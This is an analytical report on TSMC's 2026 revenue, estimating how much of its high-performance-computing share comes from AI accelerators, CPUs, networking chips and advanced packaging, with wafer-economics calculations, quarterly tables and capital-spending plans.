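AMD stacks small dies in its accelerators, while Nvidia places two very large dies side by side. In AMD's MI350 series, 3-nanometer compute dies sit on top of 6-nanometer dies that handle memory and communication. TSMC bonds the layers with a technology called SoIC, then uses CoWoS to connect the stack to high-bandwidth memory. Each accelerator therefore brings TSMC revenue from two nodes and two kinds of packaging. Smaller dies are also less likely to contain a defect, and AMD can use an older node for the parts that would gain little from the newest one.

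AMD also designs server processors, and the next generation, named Venice, uses the 2-nanometer node. TechSoda reported that AMD had completed the design for manufacture and planned to produce it in Taiwan and Arizona.

Networking chips are the least visible part of the AI build-out in TSMC's figures. Thousands of accelerators can work on one model only if they exchange data quickly, which requires specialized switch chips from companies such as Broadcom and Nvidia. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC described its 4- and 6-nanometer nodes as important for connections between HPC chips, though some of the fastest switches use 3-nanometer. TSMC was also preparing to put optical components in the same package as the switch, because light can carry data out of the package with less power than electrical signals. It aimed to start volume production in 2026.

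### Why a large chip brings in more revenue

A foundry charges mainly by the wafer, so its revenue from a chip depends on how much of the wafer the chip takes up. An accelerator die can be about 800 square millimeters and a phone processor about 100. These are round numbers, but they are realistic enough to show the difference. A standard approximation for the number of complete dies on a wafer is

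N = πr² / A − πd / √(2A),

where r and d are the wafer's radius and diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's. The second removes the incomplete dies around the edge, where rectangles do not fit a circle. For a wafer 300 millimeters across, the formula gives the following results. TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so the $20,000 in the last row is only an illustration.

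| | 800 mm² die | 100 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer area divided by die area | 88 | 707 |
| Lost at the edge | 24 | 67 |
| Complete dies | 64 | 640 |
| Revenue per die at $20,000 a wafer | $313 | $31 |

The large die has eight times the area but brings in ten times the revenue, because big rectangles waste more of the edge.

Defects widen the gap. Suppose a wafer has one random defect for every 10 square centimeters. The chance that a die has no defects is e^(−0.1 × area), with the area in square centimeters. That is 45% for the large die and 90% for the small one, leaving about 29 flawless large dies and 579 flawless small ones. Spreading the wafer's price over fewer good chips doubles the ratio to about 20. In practice the ratio is lower, because designers give large processors spare computing units, and a chip with a damaged part can be sold with that part switched off.

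An accelerator with two such dies therefore brings in at least 20 times as much wafer revenue as a phone processor on the same node, and up to 40 times if every defective die is discarded. Before allowing for defects, ten million accelerators need about 310,000 wafers, the same number as 200 million phone processors. Accelerators can thus overtake smartphones in TSMC's revenue with far smaller unit sales.

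TSMC earns more from each large chip, but for a given wafer price, it earns the same whether it cuts the wafer into 64 dies or 640. AI raised TSMC's revenue because AI customers wanted many more wafers on expensive nodes, and because the shortage let TSMC charge more. According to Culpium's sources, Wei told Apple in August 2025 to expect its largest price rise in years, and Apple had to compete for capacity because of the space GPUs take up on each wafer.

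TSMC receives a small part of what an accelerator sells for. Nvidia paid TSMC about $23 billion in 2025, roughly 11% of the $216 billion in sales that Asia Business Daily gave for Nvidia's latest fiscal year. The percentage is approximate because the periods differ by a month and chips TSMC makes in one year may be sold in the next. The rest of Nvidia's revenue covered its other costs, including memory, and its profit.

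### Advanced packaging

Advanced packaging rose from 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 to slightly over 10% in 2025, and the company expected a low-teens percentage in 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript and summary of TSMC's January 2026 call. Total revenue also grew quickly, so packaging revenue rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to a little over $12 billion in 2025.

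These percentages agree well with TSMC's accounts. Revenue from everything other than wafers rose from NT$380 billion in 2024 to NT$537 billion in 2025, or from 13% to 14% of the total. If packaging was 8% of revenue in 2024 and 10% in 2025, masks and other services brought in about NT$150 billion each year, so almost all of the growth outside wafers came from packaging. If masks and other services still made up about 4% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, packaging made up about 11%, out of the 15% that came from outside wafers.

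Some of this revenue comes from phone chips, but AI packages are the ones growing in size. TSMC measures them in reticles. One reticle is the largest area its equipment can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimeters. CoWoS-L packages of 3.5 reticles, or roughly 3,000 square millimeters, have been in production since 2024. TSMC planned volume production at 5.5 reticles for 2026 and was developing a 9.5-reticle version, which would cover more than 8,000 square millimeters. A larger package holds more processor dies and more memory, so each one can bring TSMC more revenue from both wafers and packaging.

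Packaging also limits how many accelerators TSMC can deliver, because the company must join finished dies to their memory before they can be used. Bajarin estimated that CoWoS capacity would grow by about 70% in 2026 and that demand would still exceed supply by 15% to 20%. He had toured Intel's packaging plant and thought the shortage would ease slowly, because each package has many separate pieces to assemble and test. He did not expect the shortage to end before 2028.

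## How much of the HPC share is AI

TSMC publishes no quarterly figure for AI, so AI's share of the 61% must be estimated. By TSMC's narrow definition, AI accelerators brought in about a third of HPC revenue in 2025. Adding the other chips in AI data centers, mainly central processors (CPUs) and networking chips, probably brings AI to around half of HPC revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

### TSMC's AI figures since 2023

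TSMC usually discloses AI's share of the previous year's revenue in January, using phrases such as "high teens" that cover a range of two or three percentage points. It also forecasts average annual growth over five years.

| Date | AI share of TSMC's revenue | Growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | about 6% | close to 50% a year for five years |
| April 2024 | low teens expected for 2024 | 50% a year for five years |
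| January 2025 | close to mid-teens for 2024 | doubling in 2025; mid-forties percent a year, 2024 to 2029 |
| October 2025 | | slightly above the mid-forties |
| January 2026 | high teens for 2025 | mid-to-high fifties percent a year, 2024 to 2029 |
| April 2026 | | toward the higher fifties |
| July 2026 | | stronger than before, no number |
| October 2026 | | probably higher than the January forecast |

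The first two rows cover what TSMC then called server AI processors, which included CPUs used to train or run AI models. In January 2025 TSMC replaced it with AI accelerators, a category that excludes CPUs but includes the controllers at the base of high-bandwidth memory stacks. The rise from 6% to the high teens therefore spans two slightly different definitions, but the change in definition is far too small to explain it.

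AI revenue grew faster in dollars than as a share of TSMC's total revenue. If "close to mid-teens" means 14% and "high teens" means 18%, AI accelerators brought in about $12.6 billion in 2024 and $22 billion in 2025. If the 6% share from mid-2023 held for that whole year, AI revenue in 2023 was about $4 billion.

AI revenue grew about 75% in 2025, short of the doubling TSMC had forecast. Even the most favorable reading of TSMC's descriptions of AI's share of revenue, 13% for 2024 and 19% for 2025, gives growth of 98%. A shortage of capacity may have been the reason. On the January 2026 call, Brett Simpson of Arete Research said that TSMC had been short of capacity for its AI customers since 2024, and Wei did not dispute it.

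The forecast for 2024 to 2029 has changed more than the annual rates suggest, because the difference compounds. At 45% a year, revenue grows 6.4-fold in five years, and at 57% it grows 9.5-fold:

1.45⁵ = 6.4 and 1.57⁵ = 9.5.

Accelerator revenue would grow from $12.6 billion to about $81 billion in 2029 at the first rate and about $120 billion at the second. In January 2026 TSMC expected its total revenue to grow by nearly 25% a year over the same period, which would take it to about $275 billion. At the second rate, accelerators would then make up roughly 44% of the total. Because 2025 was such a strong year, accelerator revenue would have to grow by only about 53% a year after that to reach $120 billion.

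TSMC had signaled the increase in October 2025, when Wei described growth as "a little bit better than" the mid-forties, according to Webull. In April 2026 he still placed growth within the January forecast, toward its upper end. By July he expected growth to exceed it, calling growth "stronger and stronger and stronger" in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but he gave no number because demand was still increasing. In October he said the rate "probably will be higher" than the mid-to-high fifties, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

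### One-third of HPC revenue in 2025

The full year 2025 is the best period for comparing AI accelerators with HPC, because TSMC gave a share of the same $122 billion for both:

HPC: 58% × $122 billion = $71 billion

AI accelerators: 17% to 19% × $122 billion = $21 billion to $23 billion

Accelerators therefore made up between 29% and 33% of HPC revenue. The rest of HPC brought in $48 billion to $50 billion, well above the $35 billion from smartphones. Treating the HPC share as TSMC's AI share counts all of this non-accelerator HPC revenue as AI.

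Some of TSMC's HPC revenue outside accelerators also comes from AI. That revenue rose by nearly half, from about $33 billion in 2024 to about $49 billion in 2025. The increase could be anywhere from 40% to 55%, depending on the exact AI share in each year. PCs, consoles and ordinary servers are mature markets, and their unit sales grow much more slowly.

Part of the increase came from changes in what TSMC sells. Intel was buying many of its PC processors from TSMC, and chips of all kinds were moving to more expensive nodes. Simpson estimated that TSMC's average revenue per wafer rose by around 20% in 2025, for the second year running. If that rate applied to the rest of HPC, its wafer volume would still have grown by more than a fifth. AI chips outside TSMC's definition are the most likely source of much of that growth, but TSMC does not publish the figures that would confirm this.

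### Processors and networking chips outside the definition

CPUs are probably the most important omission for 2026. Wei explained in April that TSMC excludes them because it cannot tell which ones will go into AI servers. That is a good reason to leave out the general-purpose server processors that AMD and others sell for all kinds of work, but a weaker one for the CPUs Nvidia designs to sit beside its own accelerators, since nearly all of those CPUs go into AI systems.

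By July, TSMC was describing CPUs as an additional source of AI demand. Wei linked their renewed importance to agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. He said that almost all designers of server CPUs, across the main architectures, were TSMC customers, and that TSMC was working with customers to balance its wafer supply among CPUs, GPUs and custom AI chips. TSMC must therefore know something about how its wafers are divided among these chips, even if it cannot trace each processor to a data center. EconoTimes reported that in October TSMC's AI measure still excluded server CPUs.

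TSMC's revenue figures by process node do not help separate AI from the rest of HPC. In *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, an article for the technology site The Next Platform, Morgan (2026) attributed much of the first 2-nanometer revenue to two AMD products: the Venice server processor, which TSMC's AI figure excludes, and the MI450 accelerator, which it includes.

In January, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked about demand outside AI, including for PCs, phones, networking and general servers. Wei replied that although TSMC called such products non-AI, "actually they're related to AI", and gave network switches as his example. He said this business was growing very strongly but did not give its size.

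Some AI demand may fall outside HPC. In July, Wei said that power management chips were in short supply because of demand from AI data centers. TSMC makes these chips on older nodes, including 90 and 180 nanometers, and has not said which platform they belong to. If they are counted outside HPC, they do not affect the AI part of the 61%, but the HPC share is then not a strict upper limit on TSMC's AI revenue.

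### Nvidia's 19% and the high teens

Nvidia accounted for 19% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, assuming it is the unnamed customer A in TSMC's accounts. All AI accelerators together accounted for a share in the high teens, but that total should be larger than Nvidia's part because TSMC also made accelerators for Google, Amazon, AMD and others.

The two figures can both be right if Nvidia buys enough chips that are not accelerators. With 18% as the midpoint for accelerators, the shares of TSMC's revenue must satisfy

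Nvidia's accelerators + other companies' accelerators = 18%

Nvidia's accelerators + Nvidia's other chips = 19%.

Subtracting one line from the other shows that Nvidia's other chips must exceed other companies' accelerators by about one percentage point.

Other companies' accelerators may have made up about 4% of TSMC's revenue. Bajarin's estimates imply that Broadcom paid TSMC about $5 billion in 2025, or 4% of TSMC's revenue. Some of that was for switches, but accelerators from AMD and Amazon would help make up the difference. Nvidia's other chips would then have to account for 5% of TSMC's revenue, or about $6 billion, which is roughly a quarter of everything Nvidia bought from TSMC.

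Gaming and networking could explain most of it. They made up roughly a fifth of Nvidia's sales in its fiscal year to January 2026. If TSMC received the same fraction of sales from each of Nvidia's businesses, gaming and networking chips would make up nearly 4% of TSMC's revenue. The true figure could be higher, because gaming chips have thinner margins than accelerators and manufacturing takes a larger part of their price. It could also be lower, because networking sales include cables and other parts that TSMC does not make.

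Nvidia's own CPUs could supply another percentage point or so. Its main Blackwell rack systems have one CPU for every two accelerators. Those two accelerators contain four dies of about 800 square millimeters each. If the CPU's die is 500 square millimeters, which is only an assumption, it takes up

500 / (4 × 800 + 500) = 14%

of the silicon. If two-thirds of Nvidia's accelerators shipped in this form, CPUs would account for about 9% of its spending on data-center processors, or 1.4% of TSMC's revenue. With gaming and networking, that makes a little over 5%, enough to remove the conflict.

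Packaging is a less likely explanation. TSMC's definition of AI accelerators lists types of chip and does not mention packaging, so the high-teens figure might conceivably cover only wafers, while Nvidia's 19% covers everything it paid for. But packaging made up slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If three-quarters of that was for accelerators, adding that portion would raise their share from 18% to about 25%. Other companies' accelerators would then have to bring in about $14 billion, nearly three times what Bajarin's estimates imply for all of Broadcom's purchases. TSMC therefore probably already counts most of the packaging as accelerator revenue.

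The change from 2024 to 2025 is harder to explain. Nvidia's share of TSMC's revenue rose by seven points, from 12% to 19%, while the share from all accelerators rose by only about four, from 14% to 18%. If other companies' accelerators stayed at 4% of revenue, Nvidia's purchases of other chips must have more than tripled, from under $2 billion to about $6 billion. That looks high, even though Nvidia's networking sales grew fast and 2025 was the first full year for rack systems that combined Blackwell accelerators with its own CPUs. TSMC's phrases for the accelerator share are vague, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Shares of 13% in 2024 and 19% in 2025 would remove most of it. Neither company publishes the breakdown of Nvidia's purchases needed to settle the matter.

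### Outside estimates

In July 2026, on the day TSMC reported its second-quarter results, Morgan estimated that AI made up around a third of the company's total revenue. HPC accounted for 66% of revenue that quarter, so by his estimate AI was about half of HPC revenue.

The estimate of a third is high if it covers only accelerators. Their revenue would be $13.4 billion of the quarter's $40.2 billion, compared with an average of $5.5 billion a quarter in 2025. HPC revenue was about $8.9 billion above its 2025 quarterly average, and accelerators would have to account for nearly nine-tenths of that increase, though they supplied only about two-fifths of HPC's growth in 2025. The estimate is more plausible if it includes CPUs and networking chips.

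His article has two slips that affect any calculation based on it. He gives the period of TSMC's growth forecast as 2026 through 2030, but the forecast covers 2024 to 2029. He also calculates the quarter's 2-nanometer sales as 3% of total revenue, or $1.21 billion, but the 3% is a share of wafer revenue, which is smaller.

Bajarin's forecasts for individual customers give a slightly lower estimate. He expected Nvidia and Broadcom together to pay TSMC $45 billion in 2026, about 28% of the revenue TSMC was then forecasting. That sum includes gaming chips and switches but omits AMD's accelerators and any accelerators Amazon does not buy through Broadcom, so the errors partly cancel.

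TSMC's forecasts imply that accelerators alone will make up about 19% to 29% of its revenue in 2026. The low end assumes that accelerator revenue grows 53%, to about $34 billion. By October TSMC expected total revenue to grow about 44%, to about $176 billion, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Accelerators would then make up 19% of the total. But the 53% comes from the January forecast, which Wei has since said is probably too low. TSMC's forecast for total 2026 revenue had risen by about $17 billion since January. In the extreme case that all of that increase came from accelerators, they would bring in $51 billion, or 29% of the total.

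### Three estimates for the first quarter of 2026

How much of the 61% comes from AI depends mainly on what counts as AI. The estimates below are percentages of TSMC's total revenue, which was $35.9 billion for the quarter.

| Estimate | AI part of the 61 points | Revenue | Share of HPC | What counts as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | $6.8 billion | 31% | Accelerators only, at their 2025 share of HPC |
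| Middle | 29 | $10.5 billion | 48% | Accelerators, plus CPUs and networking chips for AI |
| High | 43 | $15.6 billion | 71% | All HPC revenue above its non-AI level of early 2023 |

The low estimate uses TSMC's definition and assumes that accelerators made up the same 31% of HPC revenue as in 2025. It is probably too low even for accelerators alone, because accelerator revenue had been growing faster than other HPC revenue.

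The middle estimate takes the 2025 average for accelerators, $5.5 billion a quarter, and adds half of the $4.4 billion by which first-quarter HPC revenue exceeded its own 2025 average. The result is $7.7 billion, or about 21 percentage points of TSMC's revenue. The other 8 points cover CPUs and networking chips in AI data centers. Nvidia's purchases of these chips were about 4% of TSMC's revenue in the calculation above, and the estimate doubles that to allow for Broadcom, AMD and other suppliers. The doubling is the weakest assumption, because TSMC publishes no figure for these chips and Wei said only that networking was growing very strongly.

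The high estimate assumes that sales of non-AI HPC chips were the same in early 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, and counts the rest of HPC revenue as AI. HPC revenue in the 2023 quarter was $7.4 billion. About $1 billion of that came from AI, based on the 6% share of total revenue TSMC gave that July, which leaves $6.4 billion for other chips. The estimate is almost certainly too high, because PC chip sales were in a slump in early 2023, Intel has since bought more from TSMC, and wafer prices have risen.

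A less extreme version of the same method gives a figure closer to the middle estimate. Revenue from TSMC's other platforms rose by about 50% between early 2023 and early 2026. If revenue from non-AI HPC chips had grown at the same rate, it would have reached $9.6 billion, leaving $12.4 billion, or about 35 of the 61 percentage points, for AI. AI therefore most likely accounted for between 29 and 35 points, which is roughly half of HPC revenue and about a third of TSMC's total revenue.

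## From 61% to 68%, April to December 2026

HPC's share of TSMC's revenue rose from 61% in the first quarter of 2026 to 66% in the second and 68% in the third. Total revenue also grew quickly, so HPC revenue increased by about 45% in six months. TSMC earned slightly more in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### The second and third quarters

The second-quarter figures below come from TSMC's July call and the third-quarter figures from 张's transcript of the October call. Revenue by platform is each platform's published share multiplied by total revenue.

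| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, US$ billions | 35.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 |
| HPC share | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Smartphone share | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| HPC revenue, US$ billions | 21.9 | 26.5 | 31.8 |
| Smartphone revenue, US$ billions | 9.3 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| All other platforms, US$ billions | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Gross margin | 66.2% | 67.7% | 66.4% |

In the second quarter, HPC revenue rose by $4.6 billion while TSMC's total rose by $4.3 billion, because smartphone revenue fell. In the third quarter HPC added $5.2 billion of the $6.5 billion increase, or 80%, and smartphones added most of the rest.

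The third-quarter rise was unusual. In each of the previous three years, HPC's share had fallen between the second and third quarters as phone makers stocked up for autumn launches. Phone makers stocked up in 2026 too, but TSMC's smartphone revenue rose only 10% from the second quarter, compared with 19% a year earlier, while HPC revenue rose 22%.

The next table compares each quarter with the same quarter of 2025, with growth in US dollars.

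| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPC revenue, change on the year | +47% | +47% | +68% |
| All other revenue, change on the year | +32% | +14% | +5% |
| HPC share, change on the year (points) | +2 | +6 | +11 |

HPC's share rose 11 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the record annual gain of 13 points in early 2025. In April the share had seemed to be leveling off, after gaining only about two points in a year. It then rose faster because HPC growth sped up and growth elsewhere nearly stopped. The faster HPC growth mattered more, because even if TSMC's other revenue had grown by 17% in the year to the third quarter, its average rate over the two years to early 2026, HPC's share would have reached about 66%.

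Smartphone revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 10% from the previous quarter but was roughly the same as in the third quarter of 2025, when it was about $9.9 billion. Some news reports overstated the growth, including *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* (Deutscher, 2026), which described the 10% rise as growth from a year earlier.

Net income reached NT$763.1 billion in the third quarter, up 68.7% from a year earlier. According to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026), a report for the South Korean news site iNews24, this was TSMC's sixth record quarter in a row and beat an average analyst forecast of NT$746.3 billion. Net income rose only 8% from the second quarter, much less than revenue, but the second quarter had included a NT$63 billion gain on shares in Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese foundry. Operating profit, which excludes such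 gains, rose about 14.5%.

### AI agents and central processors

TSMC attributed its growth in 2026 mainly to demand for AI chips, and from July it emphasized AI agents. An agent fixing a bug, for example, might read the code, change a few lines, run the tests, study the errors and try again. The AI model runs on accelerators, but the tests, file searches and database queries run mostly on CPUs. An agent also calls the model many times for one task, while a chatbot might call it only once. Agents can therefore increase demand for both kinds of chip.

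In October C.C. Wei said the shift from chatbots to AI assistants was still raising demand. He also named networking chips as a source of growth, along with the spread of open-source models, which he expected to make AI cheaper to use and so increase the need for advanced chips.

TSMC did not say how much revenue agents brought in. When Laura Chen of Citigroup asked in July how growth would compare between CPUs and accelerators, Wei would not give a number. He said both use the same leading-edge technologies, so both need the same scarce wafers. A cloud company that wants more CPUs for its agents may get them only if TSMC makes fewer accelerators or finds extra capacity.

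Demand was well above what TSMC could make. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank suggested in July that demand for 3-nanometer and newer chips exceeded supply by 30% to 50%, and asked whether the true gap was larger. Wei declined to give a figure but called it "a very big gap". While such a shortage lasts, HPC revenue depends on how many wafers TSMC can produce and what it charges for them, and additional orders mostly add to the backlog.

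The AI part of HPC revenue probably grew faster than the rest. AI chips brought in an estimated $10.5 billion to $12.4 billion in the first quarter, and HPC revenue rose by $9.9 billion over the next two quarters. If AI chips accounted for between half and all of that rise, they made up roughly 50% to 70% of HPC revenue in the third quarter, or between a third and almost half of TSMC's total. The upper end is plausible because the PC market, the largest consumer market within HPC, was weak.

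### Growth at 3 and 2 nanometers

The newest process nodes supplied nearly all of the growth in wafer revenue. The percentages below are shares of wafer revenue.

| Process node | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometer | | 3% | 8% |
| 3-nanometer | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 5-nanometer | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| 7-nanometer | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| Older nodes | 26% | 23% | 21% |

TSMC reported its first 2-nanometer revenue in the second quarter. If wafers made up 85% of total revenue, as in the first quarter, the new node brought in about $1.0 billion in the second quarter and $3.2 billion in the third. On the same assumption, 3-nanometer revenue rose from about $7.7 billion in the first quarter to $13.1 billion in the third, so the 3-nanometer node contributed more to the growth even though it had been in production for more than three years.

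Revenue from the 5-nanometer node stayed near $11 billion a quarter, so its share fell only because total revenue grew. TSMC was converting some 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer wafers, and Nvidia was moving from Blackwell accelerators to Rubin, which uses the 3-nanometer node. Both changes would shift HPC revenue from 5-nanometer to 3-nanometer, but TSMC does not publish the figures needed to separate their effects.

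Only part of the 2-nanometer revenue comes from HPC. Morgan linked much of the early revenue to AMD's server processors and accelerators, but phone makers also use the node. Wei said in October that demand for the node came from both smartphones and HPC, and that TSMC expected to more than double its annual 2-nanometer capacity in 2027.

A new node lowers gross margin at first, because the equipment is expensive and early output is small. In July Wendell Huang expected 2-nanometer production to lower TSMC's margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of the year. The third-quarter margin fell by only 1.3 points, to 66.4%, so other improvements must have offset more than half of that reduction. Huang had mentioned strong demand, higher productivity and better use of capacity across nodes.

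Strong demand also lets TSMC charge more. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026), a DIGITIMES analysis, reports that supply-chain sources thought the most important message of the October call was how openly TSMC asserted its bargaining power. In July, however, Wei had said he did not want to squeeze customers out of the market and had ruled out sudden four- or fivefold price increases.

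### Memory prices and the phone market

The AI boom also hurt some of TSMC's other customers by making memory expensive. Accelerators need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, and the companies that make it also make the ordinary memory in phones and PCs. In July Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, about 18 percentage points above TSMC's.

Higher memory prices hurt cheap devices most. If the memory in a phone costs $30 more, the increase is 15% of the price of a $200 phone but only 3% of the price of a $1,000 one. The maker of the cheap phone has to raise its price noticeably, fit less memory or accept a much smaller profit. TSMC mostly supplies processors for more expensive phones, so Wei's warnings in July and October concerned consumer products and "price-sensitive" markets in particular.

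TSMC's phone business still slowed. Smartphone revenue was 31% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter, about 9% higher in the second and roughly level in the third. Expensive phones may have held up better than cheap ones, but by the third quarter they were no longer increasing TSMC's revenue in US dollars. Revenue from digital consumer electronics, a much smaller platform, fell 12% from the previous quarter.

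Weak demand may not be the only reason. Phone processors use the same 3-nanometer wafers as many AI chips, and TSMC could not make enough for everyone. Flat revenue could mean that phone companies ordered fewer chips, that they could not get all the chips they wanted, or that some deliveries moved into the fourth quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026) cites analysts who credited the record quarter to rising smartphone orders as well as AI, so a collapse in phone demand is unlikely.

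Expensive memory raises HPC's share of revenue by limiting sales of smartphones and consumer electronics, but lowers it by limiting sales of PCs, which TSMC counts as HPC. The net effect is uncertain because TSMC publishes no revenue figure for PCs to compare with the roughly $10 billion a quarter that its smartphone platform brought in.

### Four forecasts for 2026

TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth three times. The last column applies each rate to 2025 revenue of about $122 billion.

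| Date | Forecast growth in US dollars | Implied 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January | close to 30% | nearly $159 billion |
| April | above 30% | more than $159 billion |
| July | slightly above 40% | slightly more than $171 billion |
| October | about 44% | about $176 billion |

The July increase was the largest, and it came almost entirely from a better outlook for the second half. Second-quarter revenue had beaten the midpoint of TSMC's April forecast by only $0.6 billion, but TSMC raised its forecast for the year by about $12 billion. It also raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Wei said the higher spending and this year's demand were "all AI related."

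By October most of the year was over, and the new forecast was close to simple addition. TSMC expected fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion. Adding the midpoint to the first three quarters gives

35.9 + 40.2 + 46.7 + 53.3 = $176.1 billion,

which is 44% above 2025. The midpoint was also 58% above the fourth quarter of 2025, and 张 reported that it beat the average market estimate of $50.35 billion by about 6%.

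The April forecast was very cautious. Growth of 30% for the year would have meant about $83 billion of revenue in the second half. Third-quarter revenue and the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast add up to $100 billion, a fifth more. TSMC was already short of capacity in April, so part of the difference probably came from getting more wafers out of its factories. Third-quarter revenue exceeded the top of TSMC's own July forecast by almost $1 billion.

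In October, Wei said TSMC was planning prudently for 2027 because of component prices and the wider economy, the same two risks he had named in July.

### Monthly sales and December news

TSMC publishes its sales every month, in Taiwan dollars and without a breakdown by platform. October sales were NT$586.89 billion, up 14.7% from September and 59.7% from October 2025. The previous record was NT$514.81 billion in August (TSMC, 2026). In a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, 黃 (2026) attributed the October record to the peak season for iPhone chips as well as to AI, so the record doesn't by itself show that HPC's share rose again.

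By 黃's calculation, October brought in about 34% of the revenue TSMC needed to reach the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast. That calculation uses TSMC's assumed exchange rate of 31.8 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026) converted the same sales to $17.81 billion, which implies a rate of about 33. Because the forecast is in US dollars, a weaker Taiwan dollar raises the target in local currency:

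| Exchange rate | Q4 midpoint | Average needed in November and December |
|---|---|---|
| 31.8 | NT$1,695 billion | NT$554 billion |
| 33.0 | NT$1,759 billion | NT$586 billion |

At the assumed rate, sales could fall about 6% from October's level and still reach the midpoint. At the weaker rate, they would have to stay at October's level for two more months.

TSMC had not published its November sales by December 5. Taiwanese companies have until the 10th of each month to report the previous month's sales. On December 3, The Hill Ledger's *Hon Hai and TSMC post record monthly revenue* (2026) gave October as the latest month. Combined October revenue at Taiwan's 150 largest listed companies was 54% higher than a year before. TSMC and Hon Hai, which assembles iPhones and AI servers, both had record revenue that month.

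In December, *Rennen um die Zukunft* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten, reported that TSMC was expanding in the United States. Wei had said in October that the company was looking at factory sites outside Arizona, including in Texas.

### Record results and falling shares

TSMC's shares fell 2% on October 15, the day it reported record third-quarter results. Deutscher attributed the fall to a wider selloff in AI stocks that had begun the day before, after a post on X about CoreWeave's debts. CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI and buys large numbers of Nvidia accelerators. If it could no longer borrow cheaply, it might buy fewer accelerators, and Nvidia might order fewer chips from TSMC.

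The timing supports this explanation. The selling started before TSMC reported, and it hit other chipmakers harder. Samsung and SK hynix, the two large South Korean memory makers, each lost more than 8%. TSMC's US-listed shares were down almost 3% at one point in overnight trading, but 张 reported that the loss shrank to 0.6% as details of the results came out. Chip stocks recovered further after Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling.

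A larger fall followed in November. *Taiwan Semiconductor Booked a Record NT$587 Billion Month* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the US-listed shares closed at $373.45 on November 16, down 9.7% in three trading days. TSMC had announced its record October sales less than a week earlier. Monthly sales mostly reflect orders placed long before, while the share price depends on profits expected over many years. Record sales therefore do little to support the share price when investors become less sure that AI spending will last.

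## What TSMC has invested and what a fall in AI orders would do

TSMC spent $101 billion on factories and equipment from 2023 to 2025 and plans to spend another $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Most of the 2026 money will add little output before 2028. If AI orders fell in the meantime, TSMC would still have to pay for much of the new capacity. On first-quarter 2026 figures, a 20% fall in revenue would cut operating profit by about a third, though TSMC would still earn more than it did a year earlier.

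### Paying in 2026 for chips in 2028

A factory (or fab) takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, so one begun in early 2026 would open in 2028 or 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031. In January, Wei told analysts that TSMC's capital spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. He was planning for supply in 2028 and 2029.

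The lag is shorter when the building already exists. TSMC had finished the shell of its second Arizona fab by January 2026 and planned to install equipment that year and start production in 2027. A new process node takes longer. In July, Wei said that developing A14, building the capacity and ramping it up would take five to seven years.

TSMC therefore has to forecast demand well before firm orders arrive. It collects forecasts from its customers and from the cloud companies, but Wei does not simply add them up. He told analysts in July that he believed each customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives plan aggressively. If every chip designer expects to gain market share, for example, some must be wrong.

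When an analyst asked him in January about fears of an AI bubble, he replied, "I'm also very nervous about it," and said that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster" for TSMC.

### The spending plans

TSMC's spending has risen steeply in dollars but not as a share of revenue. The 2026 percentage is based on the October forecast of about $176 billion in revenue.

| Year | Capital spending | Share of revenue |
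|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $30 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 34% |
| 2026 (budget) | $60 billion to $64 billion | 34% to 36% |

The steady ratio of spending to revenue is reassuring only while revenue keeps growing. If revenue fell 20% below the 2026 forecast and spending stayed at $62 billion, spending would be 44% of revenue, as it was in 2023.

TSMC set its 2026 budget at $52 billion to $56 billion in January and raised it in July. Wei said the main reason was growing demand and the second was higher equipment prices, so part of the increase buys no extra capacity. About 70% to 80% of the budget is for advanced process nodes, about 10% for specialty technologies, and 10% to 20% for packaging, testing, masks and other items.

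TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of the year. To reach even the bottom of its spending range, it would have to spend more than $19 billion in the fourth quarter, well above its highest quarterly total so far of $15.7 billion.

AI has changed how TSMC plans capacity for its 3-nanometer node. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches a target. In April, it said it would break with that practice and add three 3-nanometer fabs, and in October it added a fourth to the plan. The dates below are from the October call, as transcribed by 张.

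| New 3-nanometer fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (first) | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (second) | First half of 2028 |
| Japan | 2028 |

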